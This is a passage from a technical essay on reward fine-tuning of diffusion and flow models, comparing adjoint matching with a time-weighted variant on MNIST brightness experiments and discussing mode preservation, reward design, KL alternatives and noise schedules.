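| 0.8 | 64 | 32 | all four modes kept |

Choosing $t_s$ therefore requires knowing more than when the modes separate. A stronger reward needs protection for longer.

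The last experiments used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The model took no input specifying which digit to generate, and the reward was the image's average brightness. The table shows the runs with brightness closest to 0.18. The last column gives the share of the rarest digit divided by the share of the most common one.

| Method | a | Brightness | Zeros | Ones | Eights | Rarest / most common |
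|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.140 | 10.2% | 9.9% | 10.1% | 0.83 |
| Adjoint matching | 10 | 0.176 | 18.0% | 3.4% | 13.1% | 0.19 |
| Weighted, $t_s=0.25$ | 37 | 0.181 | 12.0% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 0.20 |
| Weighted, $t_s=0.35$ | 92 | 0.180 | 10.6% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 0.54 |
| Weighted, $t_s=0.45$ | 227 | 0.180 | 10.5% | 9.1% | 12.4% | 0.64 |

Adjoint matching made images brighter partly by drawing more zeros and fewer ones, since ones contain less ink than zeros. The weighted version with $t_s=0.45$ made images slightly brighter still and left the shares of both digits nearly unchanged. When the reward was darkness, adjoint matching raised the share of ones from 10.1% to 19.6%, while the weighted version raised it only to 10.3%.

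The results are clear for these small problems, but Beyler and Bach leave large text-to-image models to future work. Multiplying $a$ and $w$ by the same number changes nothing, so the reward weights $a$ in the table, which range from 10 to 227 for similar brightness, mean little on their own. But with $w=1$ after $t_s$, the last run has a much weaker KL penalty relative to the reward late in generation than ordinary adjoint matching does. With a learned reward, that could encourage reward hacking in fine details.

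Whether to protect early steps also depends on the task. If the reward is for the right number of objects in the right places, fine-tuning has to make coarse changes to the image, and this weighting would limit them.

### Is the reward at fault?

Someone who prefers exact tilting can reply that the method correctly applied the reward it was given. Zeros do score higher on brightness than ones, so a developer who wants brighter digits of every kind should use a reward that compares each image's brightness with that of other images of the same digit. This reply is always available in principle, because any distribution that is positive wherever the base is positive is the tilted distribution for some reward. In the two-Gaussian example, adding $\ln\sqrt3\approx0.55$ to $a\,r(x)$ for samples in the wide mode restores equal shares exactly.

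However, the developer has to know the modes. For MNIST, a digit classifier would be enough. In text-to-image models, training tilts each prompt's images separately, so the prompt already separates some kinds of image. But a prompt for a dog leaves the breed open, and a reward for bright pictures could favour dogs with pale fur. Nobody can list every such feature in advance. Beyler and Bach doubt that changing the reward can easily solve the problem, because comparing the scores of very different images often means little. In their example, a dark image of an 8 is brighter than a bright image of a 1.

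Some methods keep exponential tilting but change the reward, without needing a list of modes. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all high-reward regions, and report better diversity and performance for language models, including ones that generate molecules. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* instead adds an extra reward.

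Lowering the reward weight is simpler, but it also reduces the wanted change. In the two-Gaussian example, reducing $a$ from 8 to 1 lowers the narrow mode's share from 63% to 56%, but leaves the wide mode's vertical variance at 0.50 instead of 0.11. *Distribution-Based Regularization* found a similar limit on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Of four KL weights for Reinforce Adjoint Matching, only one reached a GenEval score of 0.96, with a diversity of 0.174. Adding a distributional penalty raised diversity to between 0.193 and 0.225 at the same score. Reinforce Adjoint Matching only approximates the tilted distribution, so some of the lost diversity may come from the approximation.

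Raising the weight does not guarantee good samples either. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) studies a method that resamples among candidates during generation, and proves that any finite tilt leaves some probability that a sample falls below a required minimum reward. With an infinite tilt, the method keeps only copies of the best candidate.

KL may also be the wrong way to measure closeness. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) points out that there is often no canonical choice, and that a Wasserstein distance would move samples instead of reweighting them. Beyler and Bach expect this to roughly preserve mode shares, but on MNIST it would brighten the background to grey. But mode shares are not always worth preserving. *Distribution-Based Regularization* notes that a penalty towards the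 pretrained model preserves its biases along with its diversity.

### Could the accidental bias be useful?

Since weighted adjoint matching deliberately introduces a form of initial-value bias, a low-noise schedule might give some of the same protection by accident. No published experiment appears to test this hypothesis directly.

Suppose that in the two-Gaussian example the starting noise predicts the mode correctly 95% of the time but carries no information about the position within it. With $a=8$, path-KL fine-tuning would flatten both modes by the full amount and give the narrow one about 53% of the samples, compared with 63% under the exact tilt. A constant noise schedule has a similar effect on Gaussian data, where it reduces the shift most in the directions with the most variation.

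A low-noise schedule would be a crude tool for this purpose, because a single noise level determines both which features the model protects and how strongly. Too little noise also prevents wanted changes to details. Weighted adjoint matching lets the developer set the time and the strength of protection separately.

The indirect evidence is mixed. The text-to-image ablation with constant $\sigma=1$ counts against the hypothesis, because its reward was low and its diversity was no higher, although slow training could explain that. The success of the $\sin^2(\pi t)$ schedule in *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* supports the hypothesis. The paper also reports better mode preservation with noiseless control, but those runs also used a different penalty and a shortened adjoint.

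Researchers could test this directly on the two-Gaussian mixture by training to convergence at several constant noise levels and plotting the mode shares against average reward. The plot would also show the known curve for the exact tilt and the results of weighted adjoint matching. If a low-noise run kept the modes more equal at the same reward, the bias would be useful.
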